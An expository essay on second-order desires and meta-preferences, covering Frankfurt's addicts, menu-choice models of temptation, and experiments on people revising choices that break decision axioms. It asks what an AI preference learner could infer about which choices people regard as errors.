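The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the earliest of these accounts in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* alongside his own reply. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not do something. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans have second-order ones.

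He also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A person's *will* is the desire that moves them to act, and a *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. For example, a physician who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Ana has a second-order volition if she wants her desire to train to be the one she acts on on a weekday evening. She can want this only if she already has some desire to train, whereas the physician can want a craving he has never felt.

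Frankfurt then described three addicts with the same physical addiction:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He tries everything he can think of and fails every time.
- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. *Wanton* is Frankfurt's word for any creature without second-order volitions, including animals and young children. A wanton can reason well about how to get the drug. He never considers whether he wants to be moved by his craving.
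- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would try to renew it.

A learner that recorded only how often each man takes the drug could not tell them apart. The wanton also shows that a person can have a preference without rejecting or endorsing it, so if the learner sees no sign that someone objects to a craving, it can't conclude that they approve of it.

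### Preferences about preferences

A desire can be for one thing, but a preference compares two, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's basic form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, turned Frankfurt's idea into a comparison in *Preference among Preferences*, which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). He allowed a person's preferences to be among the things that the person ranks. If x ≻ y means that Ana prefers x to y, her position is:

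sofa ≻ gym

(gym ≻ sofa) ≻ (sofa ≻ gym)

The top line compares two ways of spending an evening, and the line below compares two preferences Ana could have. She can hold both views without contradiction, so she can be consistent in the economist's sense and still wish her preferences were different.

The economist Amartya Sen described a similar structure in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists give each person a single preference ranking and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. A person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", he wrote (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He proposed ranking the rankings themselves, and called the result a meta-ranking.

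To build one for Ana, start with three options: the gym, a walk and the sofa. Leaving ties aside, there are 3! = 6 ways to put them in order, and each is a ranking that she could have. Two of the six are:

A: sofa ≻ walk ≻ gym

B: gym ≻ walk ≻ sofa

A meta-ranking orders rankings such as A and B, just as A and B order the options. If Ana has ranking A but would rather have B, her meta-ranking is B ≻\* A, where the star marks a comparison between rankings. She doesn't have to compare all six rankings, but each comparison she adds gives a helper more information. Suppose C is the ranking walk ≻ gym ≻ sofa, and that B ≻\* C ≻\* A. Ana would most like to love the gym, but coming to love walks would still be an improvement.

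The construction leaves open what it means to have a preference. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2024) takes "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one had it. Ji separates this from second-order desire: a killer who has decided not to kill may still wish that he had no desire to. On Ji's definition, Ana has the preference she wants once she willingly chooses the gym over the sofa, even if she dislikes going. On Frankfurt's, she may also want to stop disliking it. A friend using Ji's definition would help her form a habit, while a friend using Frankfurt's would help her find a sport she enjoys.

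### Telling meta-preferences from other wishes

People often say things that sound like meta-preferences but express something else. A further question can usually bring out the difference.

| Statement | What it may express | Test question | Answer if there is no meta-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm hungry, but I'll swim first." | a stronger object-level desire | If eating and swimming never got in each other's way, would you still object to being hungry? | No |
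| "I want to be at the gym on Thursday." | a wish about future conduct | If a friend dragged you there and you still preferred the sofa, would you have all you wanted? | Yes |
| "It's wrong to enjoy meat." | a moral judgement | If you could lose your taste for meat tonight, at no cost, would you? | No |
| "I wish I disliked sugar." | an instrumental wish, for the sake of one's teeth | If sugar did your teeth no harm, would you still wish that? | No |

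The philosopher Charles Taylor gives the example of the hungry swimmer in another essay in Watson's collection. The swimmer puts off lunch only because of the timing and doesn't object to his hunger. Taylor contrasts him with someone who is tempted to run away but refuses because it would be cowardly. That person objects to the impulse itself, and would do so even if giving in had no other bad consequences.

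In the question about Thursday, Ana has no choice. If all she wants is to be at the gym, locking the living room would work as well as changing her preference. In Ji's model, someone with only one option shows no preference by taking it, so being dragged to the gym would not give Ana the preference she wants.

Moral judgements and meta-preferences can occur separately. A man may sincerely believe that it is wrong to enjoy meat and still not want to lose the taste for it. Another may wish he liked opera without thinking it wrong to be bored by it. Frankfurt allows people to form second-order volitions on any basis, even capriciously or irresponsibly. If a moral judgement makes someone want to be rid of a preference, that person has a meta-preference as well.

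The instrumental wish is the hardest to separate because it really is about a preference. It fits Frankfurt's definition of a second-order desire, as the physician's wish for a craving does, and a meta-ranking would include it. But someone who wants to dislike sugar only to protect her teeth doesn't object to liking sugar itself, and better toothpaste would satisfy her equally well. A machine would be wrong to treat her liking for sugar as a bias. A meta-preference counts against the preference it concerns only if the person holds it at least partly for its own sake.

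Ana's wish might not pass this test. If a pill could keep her equally fit, she might care a little less about being keener on exercise, or not care at all. Her answer might also be wrong. Frankfurt thought people could be as ambivalent and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about any others.

### Preferences about how to decide

A person can also object to the way they make decisions. *Learning (meta-)preferences* divides meta-preferences into two categories that cover such objections. An *unendorsed factor* is something that influences a person's decisions against their wishes, such as prejudice or worry. A *decision desideratum* is a property that a person wants their decisions to have but that the decisions lack, such as consistency over time.

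Suppose an employer ranks one applicant above another because of his accent, and is ashamed when she notices. If his work is also better, she would have ranked the two the same way without the prejudice. She objects to the prejudice that produced the ranking. A meta-ranking can't express this objection, because the ranking she rejects is identical to the one she would accept. Armstrong adds that people are often unaware of their prejudices, so the learner may discover one before the person has had a chance to reject it.

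Preferences are consistent over time when those held at different times agree. On Sunday, Ana prefers to go to the gym on Thursday, but when Thursday comes she prefers to stay at home. She may find each preference acceptable and dislike only the switch. In that case, going to the gym on Thursday or planning on Sunday to stay at home would satisfy her wish for consistency equally well.

Armstrong points out that the two categories overlap, since inconsistency over time can also be described as letting time influence one's decisions when it shouldn't. But the two descriptions can have different consequences, so the machine has to identify which complaint Ana is making. If she objects specifically to the sofa's extra pull in the evening, the machine should keep her Sunday preference.

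A machine that infers preferences also has to avoid inventing factors that the person doesn't endorse. A reward function implies a degree of consistency that people's choices often lack. For example, someone who follows a reward function and prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A machine that fits a reward function to inconsistent choices will need far-fetched theories to explain them. Armstrong imagines someone protesting that the position of Venus has no effect on how they feel about cigarettes. This person is right to reject the factor, which came from the machine's model and never influenced them.

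### The pie and the slice of cake

Many people want their choices not to depend on the options they turn down. Armstrong illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when a waitress offers him apple or blueberry. When she comes back a few minutes later and says there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry.

| Pies on offer | Morgenbesser's order |
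|---|---|
| apple, blueberry | apple |
| apple, blueberry, cherry | blueberry |

No ranking of the three pies fits both orders, because the first requires him to prefer apple to blueberry and the second requires the reverse. The orders also violate Samuelson's axiom. He changed his mind about two pies because of a third that he doesn't want, and most people who laugh at the story would not want to choose like that. Their wish to avoid it is a meta-preference because it is about how to choose, whether the choice is between pies, jobs or houses.

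Armstrong describes a dinner guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. Armstrong gives only this choice, but if somebody else had already taken the largest slice, the same guest would presumably take the third-largest, because the second-largest would now be the largest one left.

| Slices on the plate | The guest's choice |
|---|---|
| large, medium, small | medium |
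| medium, small | small |

The guest never takes the large slice, but its presence changes the guest's choice between the other two, so the guest breaks the same rule as Morgenbesser. Armstrong still calls the guest's choice perfectly reasonable, and most polite people would agree. They want their choices not to depend on the options they turn down, but they also want politeness to override that rule at dinner. The wish for this exception is a preference about when to follow a meta-preference, which makes it a *meta-meta-preference*.

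Redescribing the slices doesn't remove the need for the judgement that the meta-meta-preference expressed. An economist could call the medium slice a modest choice when there is a larger one on the plate and a greedy choice when there isn't, and treat these as two different options. The guest would then consistently prefer modest slices to greedy ones. But the same method would make Morgenbesser's choices consistent too, since apple pie with cherry on the menu could count as a different option from apple pie without it. Somebody still has to judge that greed is a good reason to distinguish between slices and that cherry pie is a bad reason to distinguish between apple pies.

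Another solution is to write the exception for politeness into the rule. This works for exceptions that people have already thought of, but a machine that has learned only the simple rule would treat the guest's manners as a mistake. Armstrong hoped for a machine that could come up with the rule by itself, find the cake counterexample, and correctly conclude that people would side with the guest.

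### Where the levels might stop

Someone could also have a preference about when to make exceptions, and another about that preference. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to such a series and thought only common sense and perhaps fatigue kept people from continuing it.

People have few preferences at higher levels. Three options have six strict rankings, and there are 6! = 720 ways to order those six. The number of ways to order the 720 has 1,747 digits. Nobody has a complete ranking of the 720, though people may have views on a few of the comparisons.

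The post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who suggests that, outside social matters, most people can realistically go no more than three levels above an ordinary preference. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that machines should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer.) Stanovich's example is John, a smoker who wishes he preferred not to smoke. John compares this wish with his preference for smoking and finds that he prefers the wish, which is a third-order judgement. Armstrong also stops at three levels, with meta-meta-meta-preferences, but only as a working assumption. He worried that the result might not converge with arbitrarily many levels.

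Frankfurt thought a person could end the series of higher-order desires without cutting it off arbitrarily. If someone wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, then in Frankfurt's view he has committed himself decisively. When asked whether he wants to want this, he can therefore reply that the question doesn't arise.

Watson found this unconvincing. He argued that a second-order volition is just one more desire in the conflict, and that a person can be as indifferent to their second-order volitions as the wanton is to his cravings. He also objected that calling a commitment decisive is just an arbitrary refusal to consider higher-order desires. Watson thought that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and want to act on a desire because they have judged its object worthwhile. If he is right, Ana's wish to be keener comes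 from her view that training is worth the effort, and the learner should look for that view instead of looking for higher-order desires.

An endless series of preferences about preferences would cause a machine no trouble if, from some level upwards, each preference confirmed the one below. Frankfurt's man who wants to concentrate on his work is like this, since asking him more questions would change nothing. The difficulty arises when the answers keep changing. Ana prefers the sofa but wishes she preferred the gym. On reflection, she would rather stop nagging herself and enjoy her evenings. Then she suspects that this is just laziness. Armstrong provisionally lets higher levels override lower ones, although Bruckner, in *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality*, rejects the view that second-order preferences trump first-order ones. A machine using Armstrong's rule would send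 Ana to the gym if it stopped at the second level, leave her on the sofa if it stopped at the third, and send her to the gym again if it stopped at the fourth. Ana has no preference about where it should stop, so its designers would decide how she spends her evenings by choosing the level.

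## Whether choices reveal meta-preferences

Whatever level the designers choose, the machine still has to find out what Ana thinks of her own preferences. She may never say, but her behaviour might give her away. A hopeful argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People's meta-preferences affect what they do.
2. For some of what people do, a meta-preference is the best explanation. They pay to restrict their own future choices, keep away from temptation, correct themselves and say what they regret.
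3. An observer who sees them do these things can therefore infer the meta-preference.

The argument matters for a safeguard proposed in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. A machine that questions people can shape their answers, so Armstrong suggested giving it only data it can't influence, such as a person's behaviour over the past year. The safeguard would work only if a year of behaviour were enough to identify the person's meta-preferences.

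### Meta-preferences that change nothing

The first premise is true of many people. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, struggles against his craving because he wants to be rid of it. But a meta-preference can also leave behaviour unchanged for ordinary reasons. The employer who marks an applicant down for his accent does nothing about her prejudice until she notices it.

Other people notice the problem but expect to cope. The health-club members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study expected to go more than twice as often as they did. A member who is confident she can resist the sofa has no reason to pay someone to remove it, even if she wishes it didn't tempt her. A member who has given up hope has no reason to either. A learner therefore can't infer from Ana's lack of effort that she is content.

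A learner with Ana's complete policy would do better, because the policy includes what she would do if she saw her attendance record. Most meta-preferences probably affect what a person would do in some situation, even if that situation never arises. It is harder to say whether the learner could recognise a meta-preference from that effect.

### Paying to remove the sofa

The most precise version of the hopeful argument comes from economics. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. In the morning she prefers the vegetarian dish, but she knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime, so she picks a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. She has chosen a *menu*, the set of options she will have later. A longer menu never hurts an ordinary consumer, who can ignore the options she doesn't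 want. Someone who strictly prefers the shorter menu has a *preference for commitment*.

Gul and Pesendorfer give such a person two numerical scores for each option. The *commitment ranking*, u, is how she ranks the options when each is the only one available. The *temptation ranking*, v, is how strongly each one tempts her at the time. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

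where x and y range over the options in A. She takes the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between v for the most tempting option on the menu and v for the option she takes.

Suppose that Ana has u(gym) = 5, v(gym) = 0, u(sofa) = 2 and v(sofa) = 4. On Sunday she compares three menus for Thursday evening:

| Menu | What Ana takes | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
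| gym only | gym | (5 + 0) − 0 | 5 |
| sofa only | sofa | (2 + 4) − 4 | 2 |
| gym and sofa | sofa | (2 + 4) − 4 | 2 |

When both are available, the sofa scores 6 and the gym 5, so Ana stays in. If she went to the gym, the effort of self-control would take away 4 and leave her with 1. Yet on Sunday she would give up to 3 units to have someone lock the living room on Thursday. A learner given only her evening choices would infer that she prefers the sofa, but data showing that she gave up units for the lock would be evidence of another ranking, with the gym on top.

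These three menus don't show how tempting the sofa is, because any v(sofa) of 3 or more produces the same values. To measure it, the learner needs a temptation that Ana resists. Suppose an evening in a café has u = 1 and v = 2. Offered the gym and the café, she goes to the gym (5 against 3) at a self-control cost of 2, so the menu is worth 3. Now replace the café with a lottery that gives her the café nine times in ten and the sofa otherwise. She still goes to the gym (5 against 3.3), but the lottery's v is 2.2, so the menu is worth only 2.8. This drop of 0.2 is a tenth of the difference between v(sofa) and v(café), so the sofa is 2 units more tempting than the café and 4 more than the gym.

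Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if a person sometimes exercises self-control, her preferences between menus determine both u and v, except for the choice of units and zero points, and apart from some special cases. Besides the usual consistency axioms, the proof needs one called Set Betweenness: if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then she likes the two menus combined no more than A and no less than B. This is plausible if only the most tempting option matters, but it fails if temptations add up, so that a sofa, a games console and a full fridge together are harder to resist than any one of them.

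This improves on inferring one ranking from Ana's evenings, but u and v both rank ways of spending an evening, and neither is a preference about preferences. If a pill made the sofa no more tempting than the gym, so that v(sofa) = 0, the menu with both options would be worth max(5, 2) − 0 = 5, the same as the gym-only menu. Ana would therefore pay the same for the lock whether she wants to stop craving the sofa or only wants it out of reach on Thursday. To show that she wanted a different preference, she would have to do something more unusual, such as buying the pill when the lock was cheaper.

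### Other reasons to buy a lock

The purchase is ambiguous even as evidence of what Ana wants to do on Thursday. At least four explanations fit it, and they imply different things about what a friend should do if Ana asks for the key on Thursday evening.

| Account of Ana | Why she pays for the lock | What the friend should do with the key |
|---|---|---|
| She has a meta-preference | She doesn't want the sofa's pull to decide her evening | Keep it |
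| Her present and later selves disagree | On Sunday she prefers the gym, and she expects to prefer the sofa on Thursday | Take sides with one of them |
| She likes being bound | She enjoys living by strict rules, whatever they require | Keep it, though a rule against exercise would have pleased her as much |
| She bought it by mistake | She misread the offer or gave in to a salesman | Hand it over |

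The economist Robert Strotz proposed the account with two selves in 1955. Suppose Sunday's Ana values the gym at 5 and the sofa at 2, and expects Thursday's Ana to choose the sofa if she can. She then values the three menus at 5, 2 and 2, as before. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that their model and Strotz's predict the same behaviour for people who always give in to temptation. The models still differ on whether the lock is good for Ana. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, her preferences never change, so she is better off without the temptation. In Strotz's, the lock stops Thursday's Ana from choosing what she prefers, so it can't be a clear improvement.

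Ana's value for the menu of gym and café may not tell the two models apart. The temptation model gives 3. In Strotz's model, Ana on Sunday should value the menu at 5 if she expects to choose the gym, at 1 if she expects to choose the café, and also at 3 if she thinks each choice is equally likely. If she then went to the gym every time, an economist could keep Strotz's model by supposing that she was bad at predicting her own choices.

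Field experiments give some idea of how common these motives are. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to design a savings account. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and the account paid no extra interest. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them at random, of whom 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group.

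The survey had also asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates. Some were impatient when the earlier sum was available immediately but more patient when both sums lay in the future, as we would expect if immediate money tempted them. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account, which is hard to explain by confusion alone. The result fits a meta-preference and a conflict between selves equally well. A locked account also has the advantage that relatives can't borrow from it.

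In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022) tested the mistaken-purchase account directly in an experiment with 1,248 gym members. They offered members contracts that paid a sum of money only if they went to the gym a certain number of times in the next four weeks. Members could instead take the same sum with no conditions, so choosing the contract could only lose them money. Many chose it anyway, and the contracts increased their attendance.

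The researchers also offered contracts that paid only if the member went to the gym *less* than a set number of times. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Acceptance had little to do with how inconsistent members were over time, or how inconsistent they thought they were, and information that made them more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand to noise in how people valued the contracts and to false beliefs about their own self-control.

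Noise inflates apparent demand for commitment because demand for an unwanted contract can't fall below zero. If nobody wants a contract and one person in ten ticks the wrong box, a tenth will seem to want commitment. A learner that sees Ana buy a gym contract should therefore find out whether she would also buy the opposite one. If she wouldn't, she is less likely to have bought the first one carelessly or because she likes being bound by rules of any kind. The meta-preference and the conflict between selves both remain possible explanations.

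### Every meta-preference fits

A learner might hope to settle the matter with enough tests of this kind. The No Free Lunch result rules that out. Let M stand for Ana's meta-preferences, and let the planner take them as an input alongside her reward function:

p(R, M) = π

For any policy π, any reward function R and any meta-preferences M, some planner satisfies this equation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for reward functions alone by using a planner that ignores its inputs and returns π, and the same proof works here. Adding M means the learner has to infer one more unknown from the same evidence.

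The planner doesn't have to be so artificial. Suppose that Ana pays for the lock on Sunday, complains about it on Thursday and pays again the next Sunday. Perhaps she wants to be keener on exercise, makes good decisions on Sundays and is weak in the evenings. Or perhaps she would like to stop caring about exercise. On this account, she sees things clearly in the evenings, but on Sundays, after lunch with her athletic sister, she feels guilty and buys locks she doesn't approve of. The two accounts assign her opposite meta-preferences and disagree about when she is making mistakes.

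The same is true of Frankfurt's addicts. Their complete policies differ, but without further assumptions, a learner could interpret the unwilling addict's attempts to quit as mistakes made by someone who is happy to be addicted.

This matters for Armstrong's proposal to correct revealed preferences only for what the person regards as a bias. If behaviour does not determine M, it does not determine the biases either, and the corrected preferences could be anything.

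Ana's statements don't resolve the difficulty, because speech is also behaviour. When she tells a friend that she wishes she were keener on exercise, she may be reporting a meta-preference, excusing herself, or being polite because the friend runs marathons. Each explanation combines a different M with a different planner for turning it into words. If the friend asks whether she really means it, her answer is also speech and raises the same problem.

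Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that a learner could read everything people have written, including every psychology paper and novel, and predict the sentences without learning anything about what the writers preferred. It could treat each sentence as an act the writer chose for its effects. Armstrong compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, which listeners would be unwise to take literally. He argues that adding the complete policy of every living person wouldn't help, because one of the simplest explanations would still be that everyone is fully rational and nothing they say need be true.

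The learner needs a normative assumption, and one candidate is that people choose soundly between menus. For Ana, this means that on Sunday she correctly forecasts her Thursday evenings and decides by the ranking she endorses. The calculations with the café then give u and v, and the learner can treat u as the preference she endorses and v as an influence she would rather be without. The assumption rules out the cases in which Ana feels guilty or is careless.

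Observation alone can't justify the assumption, since the guilty Ana behaves the same way. The usual defence is that temptation is weaker at a distance, so Ana can think about Thursday more calmly on Sunday than on Thursday itself. That seems reasonable for hamburgers, but distance also makes it easy to forget how unpleasant a workout is. DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym members were presumably calm when they forecast their visits, and they still expected far too many. Carrera and colleagues' results are also evidence against the assumption, at least for contracts that people first encounter in an experiment.

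A learner could instead trust what Ana says in private, when nothing depends on it, or the choices she makes after somebody points out that two of her earlier choices conflict. Experimenters have relied on choices of this second kind to study whether people want to follow the axioms of decision theory.

### People who break rules they accept

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical choices to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a standard version, the person draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. They choose between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D.

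| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then D. This breaks an axiom of Savage's theory, the *sure-thing principle*. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery the person picks, so according to the axiom those tickets shouldn't affect the decision. Without them, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C. Savage himself first chose A and D, but he changed his answer after thinking it over and later wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais didn't think the original choices were a mistake.

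Savage's reaction fits the hopeful argument. He had a preference about how to decide, his choices went against it, and he revised them when he noticed. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a version of the problem, showed them an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common response, though the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

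A later replication with 147 participants, who were paid according to their choices, had a similar result. Sixty of them broke the axiom at first, and 32 of those switched to following it after reading an argument for it. The other 87 followed the axiom at first, and 33 of those switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument. The number of people breaking the axiom therefore went from 60 to 61. What people endorse on reflection seems to depend partly on which argument they have just read, which is the problem Armstrong foresaw for machines that ask questions.

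Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by finding out what people endorsed before they made any choices. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw general rules for choosing between lotteries. Six were axioms of decision theory, including the one Morgenbesser broke, under which the choice between two options doesn't depend on a third. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted the experimenters to apply it for them or preferred to choose for themselves, and their answer could affect their pay. If someone wanted Morgenbesser's axiom applied and then chose the black lottery from black, grey and white, the experimenters would choose black over grey for them without asking.

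Some people say yes to whatever an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck added six control rules that reversed the axioms. The reversed version of Morgenbesser's rule would give the same participant grey. About 85 per cent of participants accepted each axiom, and about 10 per cent accepted each control rule.

The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the experimenters had designed to make the axioms easy to break. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who hadn't accepted it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because those who accepted an axiom had a preference about how to decide and had backed it with money, yet an observer could not have told from the lottery choices who had it.

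In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or change neither. The table gives the results for all the axioms together and for two of them separately. Independence is the axiom at issue in Allais's problem.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
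|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All six control rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Morgenbesser's rule | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Its control rule | 42 | 38% | 43% | 14% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Its control rule | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's final decisions are closer to what they want, because by then they know more about what the rules imply. If so, people's original lottery choices were mistakes in the 47 per cent of conflicts where they changed those choices, and they had been wrong to accept the rule in the 13 per cent where they gave it up. The assumption is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The many conflicts that participants left alone are also hard to interpret, and participants may have left them partly because they were tired. In a version where participants paid $1 to choose for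 themselves, and so accepted more rules and faced more conflicts, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on independence with 500 people, and its results are less favourable to Savage. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse at the same rate. They also took a test of whether people check an answer that comes quickly to mind. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it (36 per cent against 17). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If revising towards the axiom were simply a result of thinking harder, the high scorers should have favoured the axiom more than the low scorers did.

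Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. The original analysis had treated every conflict as a separate observation, which gave extra weight to people with many conflicts and to axioms with many questions. After correcting for this as far as they could, they still found that people accepted every axiom more often than its control. But people were significantly more likely to revise their choices towards the axiom than towards its control for only two of the six axioms, Morgenbesser's rule and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for Morgenbesser's rule, with smaller effects.

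So there is good evidence that many people don't want to choose as Morgenbesser did, and regard doing so as a mistake. The evidence is much weaker for independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms, even after an explanation. People may also understand the axiom and decide, like Allais, that it doesn't apply to them. Under either explanation, participants would leave their choices unchanged, and the experimenter would need to know which is right before telling anyone that they had made a mistake.

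Economists have begun to use revised choices to measure preferences. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people which of their choices broke the axioms of expected utility over time and let them reconsider, to better measure how much risk they want to take. The method is an improvement if people understand their preferences better after reconsidering. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the main experimental approaches all involve some education or "preaching". If people want to follow a rule after a researcher teaches it to them, the researcher may have either discovered a meta-preference or created one.

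### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Sammy Martin suggested in a comment on Armstrong's post that a learner could compare what people do with what they approve of, instead of teaching them anything. People often disapprove of their own behaviour, and Martin argued that this gives the learner two sources of information with different biases. A person's preferences and beliefs are the same whether they are acting or judging, so any difference between the two must come from bias. For example, people give less weight to the future when they act than when they say what they prefer.

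The idea works well for the prejudiced employer, who disapproves of decisions like hers when she examines them. A learner that noticed the difference between her decisions and her judgments of similar ones would correctly suspect that the accent had biased her.

A simple model shows how much the comparison can establish in general. Suppose that each source gives the person's preference plus a bias:

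value shown by actions = preference + action bias

value shown by approval = preference + approval bias

Ana's evenings show the gym to be worth 2 units less than the sofa. Suppose that what she approves of shows it to be worth 3 units more. The learner can subtract one equation from the other and find that the two biases differ by 5. But it has two equations and three unknowns, so many solutions remain:

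| How much Ana prefers the gym to the sofa | Bias in what she does | Bias in what she approves of |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | −5 | 0 |
| +1 | −3 | +2 |
| −2 | 0 | +5 |
| −4 | +2 | +7 |

In the top row, Ana is weak-willed and her judgement is sound. In the row that starts with −2, she enjoys her evenings at home and approves of exercise only because people like her are supposed to. The same two explanations are possible for a man who goes to musicals but approves of opera, and many people would guess that he prefers musicals.

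The comparison also misses any error that affects both sources equally. If Ana remembers workouts as worse than they were, she will work out less often and also judge working out less favorably, and the learner will mistake the effect of her faulty memory for a preference. Martin's assumption that preferences stay the same between acting and judging can fail too. Someone may enjoy a cruel joke in private and sincerely want nobody, including themselves, to tell it. Their laughter and disapproval then come from two different things they care about, and neither has to be a bias.

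A third source, such as Ana's advice to her friends, would add another equation but also another unknown bias. The learner can get an answer only by assuming something about the biases. For example, Ana prefers the gym by 3 if approval is unbiased, but by 0.5 if the two biases are equal and opposite.

Martin expected that the method would still need people to tell the learner what counts as a bias, but perhaps much less often. He thought that how much less often was an empirical question. As a first step, he proposed training one program on what people do and another on what they approve of, and seeing whether they behaved differently. That experiment would show how often the two sources conflict and about what, and so where designers most need to judge what is a bias, but the designers would still have to make that judgement themselves. If Ana approves of exercise but stays on the sofa,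 a doctor will probably take her approval as her true preference, while a gym owner who has sold thousands of unused memberships may conclude that she prefers the sofa.

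## What makes a choice a bias or an error

The doctor and the gym owner can agree on everything Ana does but disagree about whether staying in is a mistake. An *error* is any choice that goes against the person's own preferences, and a *bias* is a systematic departure from what their preferences and information call for. Both definitions depend on preferences, which the learner is still trying to infer. Economists and psychologists have therefore tried to find signs of error that an observer could recognise without already knowing those preferences.

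### Six ways to go wrong

| Kind of error | Clear case | Case on the border |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An American in London knows that traffic comes from the right, but looks left out of habit and steps into the road | Ana means to go to the gym after work and finds herself at home |
| Noise | A man offers $11 for a bottle of wine on Monday and $13 for an identical one on Tuesday | A diner orders a different dish every week |
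| False belief | A woman who hates hot food orders a curry because the waiter wrongly told her it was mild | A gambler bets on tails because the coin has just come up heads three times |
| Ignorance of an option | A man orders soup without realising that his favourite dish is on the back of the menu | A man throws away letters about health screening unopened |
| Bias | A student offers more for a box of chocolates because she has just seen a high number | A customer offers less for a box of chocolates because the seller is rude |
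| Limited computation | A household compares a dozen complicated tariffs for the same electricity and picks an expensive one | A shopper looks at thirty jams and buys none |

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give the example of the American pedestrian in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, and say that many such visitors are hurt or killed. Correct information would have helped the woman with the curry and the man with the soup, and a good calculator would have helped the household, but the American already knew everything he needed to know.

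Each borderline case has a second explanation. Ana's lapse may have been convenient, and the diner may like variety. The gambler's false belief misleads him in the same direction every time, so it is also a bias. The man with the letters chose to stay ignorant, and the shopper may have decided that finding a better jam wasn't worth reading thirty labels.

Even the clear cases are clear only because their descriptions include what the person wants. Without the words "who hates hot food", a reader couldn't rule out that the curry was a pleasant surprise.

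### Broken axioms

Economists usually say a person errs when their choices are inconsistent, meaning that they break an axiom of rational choice such as transitivity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second axiom says that adding a third option should not change which of the first two a person prefers.

An axiom restricts how choices fit together, so a single choice can't break it. A woman who believes every waiter can order consistently all her life and still regret every dinner. The man with the wine is inconsistent, since he would refuse the bottle at $12 on Monday and buy it at that price on Tuesday, but he hardly needs help. Whether the American is inconsistent depends on how an observer describes his options. His step into the road conflicts with the care he takes at home only if crossing in London and crossing in New York count as the same act, so the observer has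 to assume which differences between situations don't matter. People may also reject the axiom itself. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised choices that broke an axiom, but Allais saw nothing wrong with such choices.

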